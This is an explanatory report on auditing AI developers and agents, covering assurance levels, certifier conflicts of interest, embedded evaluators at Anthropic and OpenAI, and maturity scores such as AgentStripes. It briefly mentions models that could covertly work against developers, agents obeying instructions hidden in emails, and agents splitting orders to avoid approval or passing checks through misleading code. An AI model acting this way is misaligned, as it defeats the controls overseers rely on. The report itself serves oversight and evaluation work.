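Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The levels rate how much confidence an audit can support. A bad result from a high-level audit would therefore be more trustworthy than a good result from a low-level one.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence in the conclusion | Treatment of possible deception |
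|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through its ordinary interface, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | No glaring problems in the system examined | The auditor mostly takes the company's word and couldn't detect concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Several months or more | Some view of the system's internals, samples of training and test logs, safety documents, past incidents and staff interviews | Practice matches policy in the areas sampled | The auditor can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but assumes the company isn't actively deceiving them |
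| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with authority to examine anything | The conclusion about the whole company is very likely true | The auditor can catch most concealment, but perhaps not tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice by several teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | The auditor looks for deliberate deception, though an unknown technique might still work |

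The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report, and the paper treats that review as one of the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 the paper estimated that AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of the year. It said AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if developers and funders soon invested heavily in the necessary tools.

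They estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 would cost $1 million or more, and the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. The hypothetical distributor would be unwise to spend $300,000 to examine a purchasing agent whose faulty orders cost it $160,000 a year. The scale is more relevant to the developer of the agent's underlying model.

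The paper also recommends a body to supervise auditors, as the PCAOB does in finance, along with accreditation for auditors and legal protection for good-faith safety research. Under its proposals, governments would require audits when buying AI for important uses and would settle insurers' questions about AI exclusions. Developers and funders would pay for research into the two highest levels and try them out early. Some of the paper's many authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI developers, and two work at AIUC. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations could also gain work if audits became normal.

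The next table compares the three schemes.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | AI Assurance Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Requirements for managing AI | Requirements for agents, revised quarterly | The developer's claims and policies, regulations and industry practice |
| Systems in scope | The activities the organisation chooses | An AI agent | One system at AAL-1, rising to the whole company |
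| Access | Mainly documents, records and interviews | Documents, and attempts to make the agent fail | Ordinary interface at AAL-1, full access from AAL-3 |
| Independence | A separate certification body, which the organisation pays | Accredited auditors, under a standard whose owner sells insurance | Disclosure of conflicts at AAL-1; from AAL-3, someone other than the developer pays |
| Period | Normally three years, with yearly audits | Repeated tests against a changing standard | A few weeks to continuous |

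None of these schemes establishes that certified companies suffer fewer failures, which would take a study of what happened to them afterwards.

### Can a certifier also sell the insurance?

AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it can sell more certificates and insurance if more companies pass. Credit rating agencies face a similar problem, because the companies and banks that issue bonds pay for the ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed, and investors bore the losses.

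AIUC can reply that insurance makes its position different. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". By that reasoning, AIUC would bear the losses if it certified and insured a dangerous agent. That would improve on the rating agencies' business model, since they didn't automatically have to compensate investors whenever a highly rated bond failed.

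But the reply works only if AIUC pays enough of the claims itself. Suppose a certifier earns $50,000 a year from each customer it certifies and insures, and is considering an agent that should fail. The agent has a 3% yearly chance of causing a $5 million loss, compared with 1% for a sound agent, so passing it adds $100,000 a year to expected claims. A certifier that pays every claim would lose $50,000 by passing the agent. If other insurers pay 90% of each claim, the certifier's share of the extra cost is only $10,000, and it gains $40,000 by passing the agent. In this example, the certifier has a financial interest in an honest result only if it bears more than half the losses.

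Goldman reported that AIUC was working with insurance partners, but her article doesn't name them or explain how they would share the losses. Those partners would have their own reasons to check AIUC's work, and they could stop backing its policies if claims were too high. But they might take a while to notice that certificates were unsound. With 100 customers like those in the example, they would expect one large loss a year if the certificates were sound and three if they weren't. Even with sound certificates, three or more losses would occur in about 8% of years, so one bad year wouldn't prove that the certificates were unsound.

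AIUC and its partners would not bear every loss. Insurance is optional, according to Drata, so a company could get the certificate without buying cover. If the distributor did that and its agent's advice led to a fire, AIUC would suffer only damage to its reputation.

Kvist compared AIUC's work with crash tests, which he said car makers leave to independent bodies. Insurers pay for some of the best-known American crash tests because they bear the cost of accidents, and they don't make their money by selling good ratings to car makers, so the comparison is less favourable to AIUC than he suggests. A closer equivalent would be a group of insurers that jointly paid for tests of AI agents and published all the results.

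AIUC also has personal and financial links to AI developers. Kvist used to work at Anthropic, and Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, invested in AIUC. These links are a good reason for someone outside AIUC to repeat a sample of its tests, particularly on agents that use Anthropic's models, though they don't show that any certificate is wrong.

The restaurant chain could ask the hypothetical distributor what share of a claim the certifier would pay from the certifier's own money, and how many applicants the certifier has failed. A certifier that had never failed anyone might have unusually good applicants, or might give them enough help that they all pass, but the chain would be right to look further.

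### When a company writes its own standard

Auditing a company against its own rules gives it a reason to write rules that are easy to meet. Suppose an auditor finds that one in twenty of the hypothetical distributor's orders above $5,000 went out without the required approval. The distributor could improve its approval process, or it could raise the threshold to $50,000. If it raised the threshold, the next audit would find hardly any violations, but the purchasing agent would be more dangerous because it could place larger orders without approval.

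AI developers' safety policies have the same weakness. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026, describes the safeguards it intends to have as its models become more capable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

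If Anthropic had carried on without adequate safeguards, an auditor could have reported a breach of the old policy, but the same conduct might comply with the new one. The auditor would now also need to judge whether a competitor was close behind, which depends partly on other companies' secrets. Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, since a pause by one company might not reduce the danger much if its rivals continued. But compliance with the new policy is weaker evidence of safety than compliance with the old one.

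A reviewer learns more by examining whether a company's reasoning supports its conclusions than by simply checking that the company published a report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about its use of its own models. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, its framing and the breadth of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

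People can also disagree about whether a company has reached one of its own thresholds. In November, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That was one person's reading of the policy, and Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis. An outside auditor can do little except disagree in public if the company that sets the threshold also has the final say on whether it has been crossed.

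Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge a company against regulations and industry practice as well as its own policies, and choose their own tests. This would also make the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 more useful. At the distributor, an auditor could at least report every change to the rules since the previous audit, so a customer could see that the improvement came from a higher threshold.

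### What came of the September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access". The two companies have since carried out these promises quite differently.

#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving this access to a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require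 redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but conceded that the comparison is imperfect; a bank, for instance, doesn't choose its examiner.

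Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions, while those in the lowest need its approval. The lowest tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

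Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture, a large consultancy, is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that rule. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's money to survive, but it could still lose a valuable partner by publishing a damaging report.

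METR avoids some of these pressures. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments. AI companies do give it access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could make METR's work harder by withdrawing them.

#### What redactions leave for readers

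Outside readers can still miss much of the evidence behind an independent assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

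Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the work began before the September pledge and is separate from it. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

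This is a reasonable argument for redacting technical details, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's access was still worth having. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. Without METR's access, readers wouldn't have known how close the estimate was to two or how unsure Anthropic was.

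#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November and set out rules for dispute resolution, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication of results. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord. The table draws on the ITPro article, thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

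| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
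| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful subjects for competent outsiders to study, but the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. And if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, but an employee with a complaint about management may be unwilling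 to talk on those terms.

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees may have made others more reluctant to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed them in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

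OpenAI responds that there are no agreed standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Mother Jones is the programme's harshest critic, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but much of its criticism is based on terms that the assessors and OpenAI published.

Apollo's four months would be long enough for an AAL-2 audit, and its access to unreleased models and training records goes beyond AAL-1. But AAL-2 also requires a broader review of how the company works. According to thezvi, none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Favourable reports from all four would therefore be evidence about particular models and tests, with little bearing on whether anyone at OpenAI can and would stop a dangerous system in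 time. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is better suited to that question, because METR may publish findings on the company's practices.

### After the supplier replaces the model

The hypothetical distributor gets two certificates in March, one for its management system under ISO/IEC 42001 and one for its customer-service agent under AIUC-1. In the AIUC-1 tests, the agent gives dangerous answers to two of 1,000 questions about gas ovens. In June the developer replaces the model behind the agent. The restaurant chain sees both certificates on the distributor's website in August.

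The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still relevant, since the distributor's policies and responsibilities haven't changed. It gives the chain some reason to think the distributor has a procedure for handling a new model, but it doesn't show that anyone followed the procedure in June. The chain can ask for the record of that change, including who approved it and what they tested.

The AIUC-1 certificate has lost more of its value. Some of the evidence behind it still applies, such as the limits in the ordering software that the new model can't override and the logs of what the agent does. But the two dangerous answers came from a model the distributor no longer uses, and the new one might give more or fewer. It might also follow its written instructions less reliably, or use its tools in ways the testers never saw.

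The certificate's expiry date doesn't protect against a change of model, which can happen at any time before then. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should state the conditions under which their findings hold and automatically withdraw the findings when an important condition fails. The distributor's certificate could name the model version tested and lapse if the distributor didn't repeat the tests within, say, 30 days of a change. The unsigned *AIUC-1* reference similarly counts a certificate only if it meets the latest quarterly version of the standard.

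The distributor could repeat the test with the same 1,000 questions, plus some new ones in case the developer has trained the model on the old set. If the new model gives twelve dangerous answers to the original questions, the distributor should stop it from advising on gas until an engineer has investigated. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the two models were equally safe. If the new model gives three, the test hasn't detected a meaningful change, though an engineer still needs to check the agent's answers.

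Even without understanding the model, the restaurant chain can ask the distributor which model version is in use today, which version the auditor tested, and what the results of any tests since June were. If the distributor can't supply these answers, the chain should treat the agent's advice about gas as untested and ask a qualified engineer to connect the oven.

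## Can safety maturity be measured with a score?

A certificate shows only whether a company passed. Boards and investors often want a finer comparison, such as whether the hypothetical distributor controls its agents better than a rival does, or better than it did last year. Maturity models rate how developed an organisation's or a product's practices are on a scale of levels, and people increasingly apply them to AI.

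*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual design of maturity scores to the Capability Maturity Model of the late 1980s. That model rated software organisations on a scale, typically with five levels, from chaotic to continuously improving.

### How to build a maturity model

The designer of a score starts by choosing which practices to rate. For the hypothetical distributor, these might be the nine parts of control described earlier (the list of agents, owners, permissions, approvals, monitoring, stopping, recovery, supplier changes and incident reporting), plus staff training. If the designer leaves a practice out, a company can neglect it without losing points.

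The designer then describes what each rating means. For stopping an agent, 0 might mean that nobody knows how to do it, 1 that there is a written procedure, 2 that a named person can do it at any hour, and 3 that staff have practised it in the past three months and met a time limit. Assessors are more likely to give the same rating when the descriptions are this specific.

An assessor next gathers evidence and rates each practice, and the rating depends heavily on that evidence. An assessor might give the distributor's stop procedure a 2 after reading it, but a 1 after watching the Saturday drill, when stopping the purchasing agent took 3 hours and 40 minutes.

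Finally, the assessor combines the ratings into a single score or level. The rule for combining them can matter as much as the ratings.

### Rating a company or a product

Some assessment schemes rate an organisation and others rate a single product. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both from ordinary software. OWASP SAMM and BSIMM rate a company's software security programme, while the Common Criteria rate how rigorously a laboratory has examined one product.

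A good organisational score, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, is weak evidence about any single agent. A good score for one agent is also weak evidence about the company, since the hypothetical distributor could buy a well-built agent and not monitor it. An insurer covering the gas advice needs to know about the agent, while the distributor's board needs to know about both the agent and the company.

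Level numbers can also mean different things. In *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for judging whether a company's agent is ready for use, a Level 2 agent needs human approval before every action, and a Level 3 agent can take limited actions by itself. The distributor's purchasing agent, which places orders of up to $5,000 by itself, would be at Level 3 if its limits and monitoring were adequate. It wouldn't necessarily be safer than a Level 2 agent, because an agent's freedom also rises with its level.

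Companies can rate themselves or be rated by an outsider. Self-assessment is cheap, and the staff know where to look, but they may share the blind spots that caused a problem and usually want a good result. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) includes a six-level self-assessment of how a company decides which people and AI systems may make which decisions. The paper presents it as a way to plan improvements and states that it isn't empirically validated. If the hypothetical distributor's purchasing manager rated the approval rule, they might give it a 3 because a human approves every large order. An outside assessor who planted 20 faulty orders and saw the approver catch 12 would probably give it a lower score.

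### Averages, minimums and gates

Suppose an assessor rates the hypothetical distributor from 0 to 3 on each of the ten practices. It gets 3 on nine of them and 0 on stopping its agents. Its minimum is zero, but its average is 90% of the maximum, which looks excellent even though the company can't switch off an agent that goes wrong.

Giving the important practices more weight helps only a little. If stopping counts three times as much as each of the other practices, the distributor still scores 75%. Its score would fall below 50% only if stopping counted for more than the other nine practices combined.

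A designer can instead use the lowest rating. The ML Test Score, a checklist for machine-learning systems that Naik and colleagues describe, takes the lowest of four section scores so that a team can't neglect one of them. *The CASE Framework* compromises by giving most of the weight to the weakest of four layers of control. It rejects averaging, arguing that failures spread between layers, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in another. If the distributor's lowest rating had 60% of the weight and its average had 40%, it would score 36%. To raise its score, a company would have to start with its weakest practice, which is probably the right place to start.

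Scoring a company by its weakest practice treats every weakness as equally serious. A company that neglects staff training gets the same zero as one that can't stop its agents, or one that does nothing at all. A gate avoids this by setting minimum scores for only a few critical practices. A company that misses one of them can't be rated above a certain level, however well it does elsewhere.

The next table compares the distributor with two rivals. The gate limits any company rated below 2 on stopping to a score of 25%.

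| Hypothetical company | Average | Minimum | Average with a gate on stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor: 3 on nine practices, 0 on stopping | 90% | 0 | 25% |
| Rival A: 2 on all ten practices | 67% | 2 | 67% |
| Rival B: 3 on nine practices, 0 on staff training | 90% | 0 | 90% |

On the same evidence, the distributor ties for first place under the average, ties for last under the minimum, and is alone in last place under the gate. An investor who sees only the final score needs to know which rule produced it.

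The designer also needs a rule for missing evidence. If the distributor refuses to let the assessor see a stop drill, and the assessor leaves that practice out, the distributor's average rises from 90% to 100%.

### AgentStripes, a score for one agent

AgentStripes (Naik et al., October 2026) combines a weighted average with gates. It rates one released version of an AI agent from 0 to 7 stripes. Assessors check 40 capabilities in 12 areas, such as whether runs have a limit, actions with real-world effects wait for approval, and passwords and keys are protected.

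Each capability gets a rating from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). The assessors separately record how they know, and stronger evidence earns more credit.

| Evidence for the rating | Credit |
|---|---|
| None the assessors could use | 0 |
| Documentation | 0.50 |
| Code or configuration (0.90 for three capabilities that no run could demonstrate) | 0.70 |
| The developer's own runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
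| Published tests that anyone can repeat | 0.95 |
| Tests by the assessor or an independent third party | 1.00 |

The credit for a capability is its rating divided by 3, multiplied by the credit for the evidence. An adequate safeguard (rated 2) that is visible in the code earns 2/3 × 0.70, or about 0.47. A strong one (rated 3) that appears only in the documentation earns slightly more, at 1 × 0.50, or 0.50. Naik and colleagues therefore report the ratings and the evidence separately, alongside the combined score.

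The overall score is a weighted average of these credits on a scale from 0 to 100. Capabilities have a weight of 3, 2 or 1 depending on how much harm a weakness could cause. Every 12.5 points earn a stripe, up to seven, but three gates can hold the agent at a lower level:

- The basics gate holds an agent at 0 stripes if its purpose is undocumented, other people can't run it, its tools have no clear descriptions, or its secrets are exposed.
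- The safety gate holds it at 1 stripe if any of six important safeguards is less than adequate. These include limits on runs, control over consequential actions and, for agents that write code, running that code in isolation.
- The demonstration gate holds it at 2 stripes until someone has shown the safety behaviours in actual runs. The developer's own runs allow up to 4 stripes, tests that others can repeat allow 6, and only independent tests allow 7.

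Suppose the hypothetical distributor's purchasing agent scores 60 points, enough for four stripes. The agent can split large orders to avoid approval, so the assessors rate its control over consequential actions at 1, and the safety gate limits it to one stripe. If the developer fixes this and the agent passes the other safety checks, it gets two stripes. It can get four once the developer demonstrates all the safety behaviours in runs.

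In the demonstration, the developer must repeat every scenario at least five times without failure. To test whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in emails or web pages, the assessors require at least 20 attacks that the developer hasn't seen.

#### What happened with 30 real agents

Naik and colleagues tried the method on 30 public repositories of code for AI agents, written mainly in Python. Each had at least 500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Three AI judges, all running Anthropic's Claude models, rated each agent from its code and documentation.

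None of the agents got more than two stripes, but this isn't evidence that they were unsafe. The demonstration gate requires runs for a third stripe, and nobody ran the agents. Seventeen agents got one stripe and one got two. The level was undetermined for the other 12, with nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two.

These 12 results were unclear because of how the researchers chose the evidence. A program selected at most 90,000 characters from each repository for the judges to read, based partly on file names. Whenever the judges couldn't rate a capability that a gate depended on, the material they needed was in the repository but the program hadn't selected it.

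The safety gate determined the result for 20 agents. The most common weaknesses were running generated code without isolating it from the host computer (16 agents) and inadequate control over consequential actions (15). Three of the seven software frameworks, which developers use to build their own agents, failed the gate only because a safeguard they offered was switched off by default. A company using one of these could fix that weakness by changing a setting, but it couldn't tell this from the number of stripes.

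#### How repeatable were the levels?

When a new panel of judges reviewed the same evidence, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In another comparison, covering 22 repositories, both the judges and most of the evidence changed, and only 11 levels stayed the same, about what chance would produce.

The change of evidence probably mattered more than the change of judges. Eight repositories had a new panel but the same evidence, and all eight kept their level. Even in the comparison where half the levels changed, the two panels gave identical ratings in 84% of cases where both rated a capability. But a different selection of files could determine whether the judges could rate a gate capability, and one such capability can change the level.

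A company that hires an assessor should therefore ask who chose the documents. Two assessors who read different files about the hypothetical distributor's purchasing agent could reach different levels even if they agreed about everything they had both seen.

The figure of 27 out of 30 isn't evidence that the levels were right. All the judges came from one family of models, so they may have made the same mistakes, and Naik and colleagues didn't compare the judges with human raters.

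The levels also depended heavily on where the researchers set the gates. Requiring a rating of 1 instead of 2 at the safety gate would have changed 13 of the 30 levels, whereas none of the 2,000 random combinations of weights, credits and similar settings they tried changed more than one. The researchers set the gates by their own judgement and revised the rules after seeing results from the same 30 repositories. Under the earlier rules, 26 agents had one stripe, four had two and none had zero. Under the later rules, with each unclear result counted at the lower end, nine had zero, 20 had one and one had two.

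Naik and colleagues say that AgentStripes is not a validated instrument. They warn against using it to approve an agent for deployment, certify it, rank it publicly or predict incidents. All five work at Algen.AI and tested their own method, so an outside trial would be valuable. But they measured how often their levels changed. None of the other maturity, readiness and governance models for agents that they examined reports this.

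### Models that rate organisations

The Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model is broader than AgentStripes. It places a company on one of five levels based on its practices in 12 areas of governance. According to *The CASE Framework*, simulations linked higher levels to fewer risk incidents and less uncontrolled spread of agents. Naik and colleagues classify the model as validated only by simulation. A simulation can show what follows from its author's assumptions, but not whether real companies at level 4 have better control than those at level 2.

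The assumptions in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) are unusually easy to see. Its five-level model for employees' use of personal AI accounts for work counts how many of seven types of security tool a company uses. Companies use three at level 3, six at level 4 and all seven at level 5.

The model then calculates the gap between the risks a company ought to control and those for which it can enforce its rules. The remaining gap equals the original gap multiplied by (1 − 0.90 × the share of tools in use), so it shrinks by about 39% at level 3, 77% at level 4 and 90% at level 5. Bello and Hastings set the 90% figure themselves, and they describe the model as "deterministic and parameterized, not empirical". The formula also gives a badly configured tool the same credit as a well-configured one.

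The calculation leaves out training, accountability and culture because putting numbers on them "would manufacture unsupported precision". This is sensible, but it omits much of procedural control, so the hypothetical distributor could reach the top score with an approver who accepts everything.

Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as banking, defence and aviation about using generative AI in software. Two of the researchers had published a five-level maturity scale in 2025, but after the interviews the team came to think that a single scale hides more than it shows. They replaced it with eight separate scales, including ones for the agents' authority, human oversight and traceability.

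In Bosch and colleagues' scheme, a company should match its controls to the authority it gives its agents, so a higher level isn't always better. At the hypothetical distributor, light oversight might suit an agent that only drafts replies for staff to edit, but it would be inadequate for the purchasing agent. The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to test. They also concede that a ladder is easier to explain to executives, who might find eight ratings hard to compare.

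A scale can also fail by giving every company the same result. *The CASE Framework* used public information to rate 35 companies' AI deployments against a five-level model, and all 35 scored in the lowest band. The companies may control their agents badly, or they may publish too little to earn a higher score. Either way, an investor couldn't use the levels to choose between them.

### The AI Safety Index

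The best-known scores for AI developers come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, from July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. It uses evidence collected up to 3 June, so it doesn't cover METR's access to Anthropic, which began in October.

The institute collected research papers, policies, news reports and test results, and sent each company a survey. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in each area. They could choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

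| Company | Overall grade and score | Best area | Worst area | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | B- | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | B- | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | C- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | C- | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D- | F | No |
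| Mistral | F (0.33) | D- | F | No |

The overall grade is an average, so a very low grade in one area doesn't cap it. Every company's lowest grade, or joint lowest, was for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping highly advanced AI under control. If the institute had used each company's lowest grade as its overall grade, Anthropic would have got a D+ and six of the nine companies would have failed.

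Small differences in score can look more important than they are. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, missing the institute's 2.3 threshold for a C+ by 0.02. The institute had also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the seven experts disagreed by much more than 0.02.

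All five companies that answered the survey scored higher than the four that didn't. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer. But answering is also one of the 37 indicators, and the survey gave the experts evidence about subjects that companies often keep private, such as whistleblowing and the internal use of models. AgentStripes has a similar problem, since agents whose capabilities the judges could rate more completely also tended to get higher scores. In both cases, it is hard to tell how much a high score reflects good practice and how much it reflects the information available.

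Some indicators, such as whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, have little to do with control. The experts judged that what leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI said about safety was an unreliable guide to their companies' practices, which is a reason for caution about an index that relies largely on public information.

The experts' comments are often more useful than the grades. The experts couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override its Safety Advisory Group. An investor could raise either point directly with the company concerned.

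### When a company learns the scoring rules

Suppose the hypothetical distributor learns that its assessor will give a 2 on stopping agents for a written procedure alone. A consultant writes one in an afternoon, but stopping the purchasing agent on a Saturday still takes 3 hours and 40 minutes. The distributor's average nevertheless rises from 90% to 97%, and its final score rises from 25% to 97% because it now passes the gate.

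A gate makes this kind of gaming more rewarding, because one document can raise the whole score. The assessor should therefore demand the strongest evidence, such as a stop drill at a time the company didn't choose, for the practices that have gates.

AgentStripes is open to the same tactic at its lower levels. Suppose a developer wrote documents claiming strong versions of all 40 capabilities, offered no other evidence, and the judges believed every claim. The agent would score 50 points, enough for four stripes, and would pass the basics and safety gates, which depend on the rating and not on the evidence for it. The demonstration gate would limit it to two stripes, the most that any of the 30 real agents earned.

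The judges and the automatic checks would probably catch some false claims, because they also read the code. Naik and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and propose requiring evidence from code for almost every gate. Applying this rule to the 30 agents would have lowered 12 of their levels. They also mention that developers could write misleading code, such as a limit on runs set so high that it never applies, or an approval step that grants approval by default.

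Experts who use their judgement can be harder to fool than a fixed formula. Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well in the Future of Life Institute's index, but the index also criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which could discourage people from speaking out. Someone who only counted policies would have missed that problem. But a different panel of seven experts might weigh the same evidence differently, so scores that rely on judgement may be harder to repeat.

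An assessor can also keep some of the test secret or change the questions. AgentStripes uses attacks the developer hasn't seen, and the assessor repeats a random sample of any runs the developer submits. Changing the questions every year would make it harder to prepare misleading answers, but also harder to tell whether a company had improved. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition partly to track companies over time.

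Companies can work towards a score honestly. The institute publishes its index to put pressure on companies' reputations, and a company that adopts a real safeguard to get a better grade is still safer. The distributor would have a good reason to hold stop drills if its assessor gave points for the drill and none for the document.

### What a score is still good for

A score is most useful inside the company, where managers can use it to decide what to work on. The hypothetical distributor's managers can see from its 0 on stopping agents where to start, whatever they think of the 90%. Naik and colleagues also recommend an improvement for each capability. For an agent that could run forever, for example, they recommend that the developer limit its steps and also its time or spending.

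Scores can also help an assessor decide where to look. The distributor has 230 agents, too many to test thoroughly. Its staff could rate each one, and an outside assessor could examine the 20 with the lowest scores. The assessor should also examine a few high-scoring agents chosen at random, in case the staff rated them too generously.

A company can track its own score over time if the scoring rules, the evidence and the kind of assessor stay the same. Suppose the distributor's average rises from 67% to 77%. The distributor may have gone from 0 to 3 on stopping its agents, or it may have made small improvements to three sets of documents. The board should ask which ratings changed and what evidence the assessor saw.

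Comparisons between companies are riskier, but a large gap is more informative than a small one. Anthropic's lead over Mistral in the index, 2.66 to 0.33, probably reflects some real difference in safety practices as well as in openness. An investor should ignore Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba Cloud.

Naik and colleagues require an assessor to report the number of stripes with the possible range, the date, the version of the method, the strength of the evidence, and whether the assessor was the developer, a customer or someone independent. The result lapses when the developer releases a new version of the agent, and anyone reusing a result more than 12 months old must repeat the assessment. The distributor's board could add similar detail to its quarterly report by replacing "90%" with "Stopping agents: 1 out of 3, based on a Saturday drill that a director watched".

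## What can tests, drills and incident records show?

A stop drill that a director watches is better evidence of operating effectiveness than a rating based on documents, because the director sees whether the control works when someone uses it. Planted errors, samples of an agent's actions and recovery exercises share this advantage. But a company can design any of these tests to be almost impossible to fail, and even a run of successes in fair tests proves less than most people expect.

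### Stop drills

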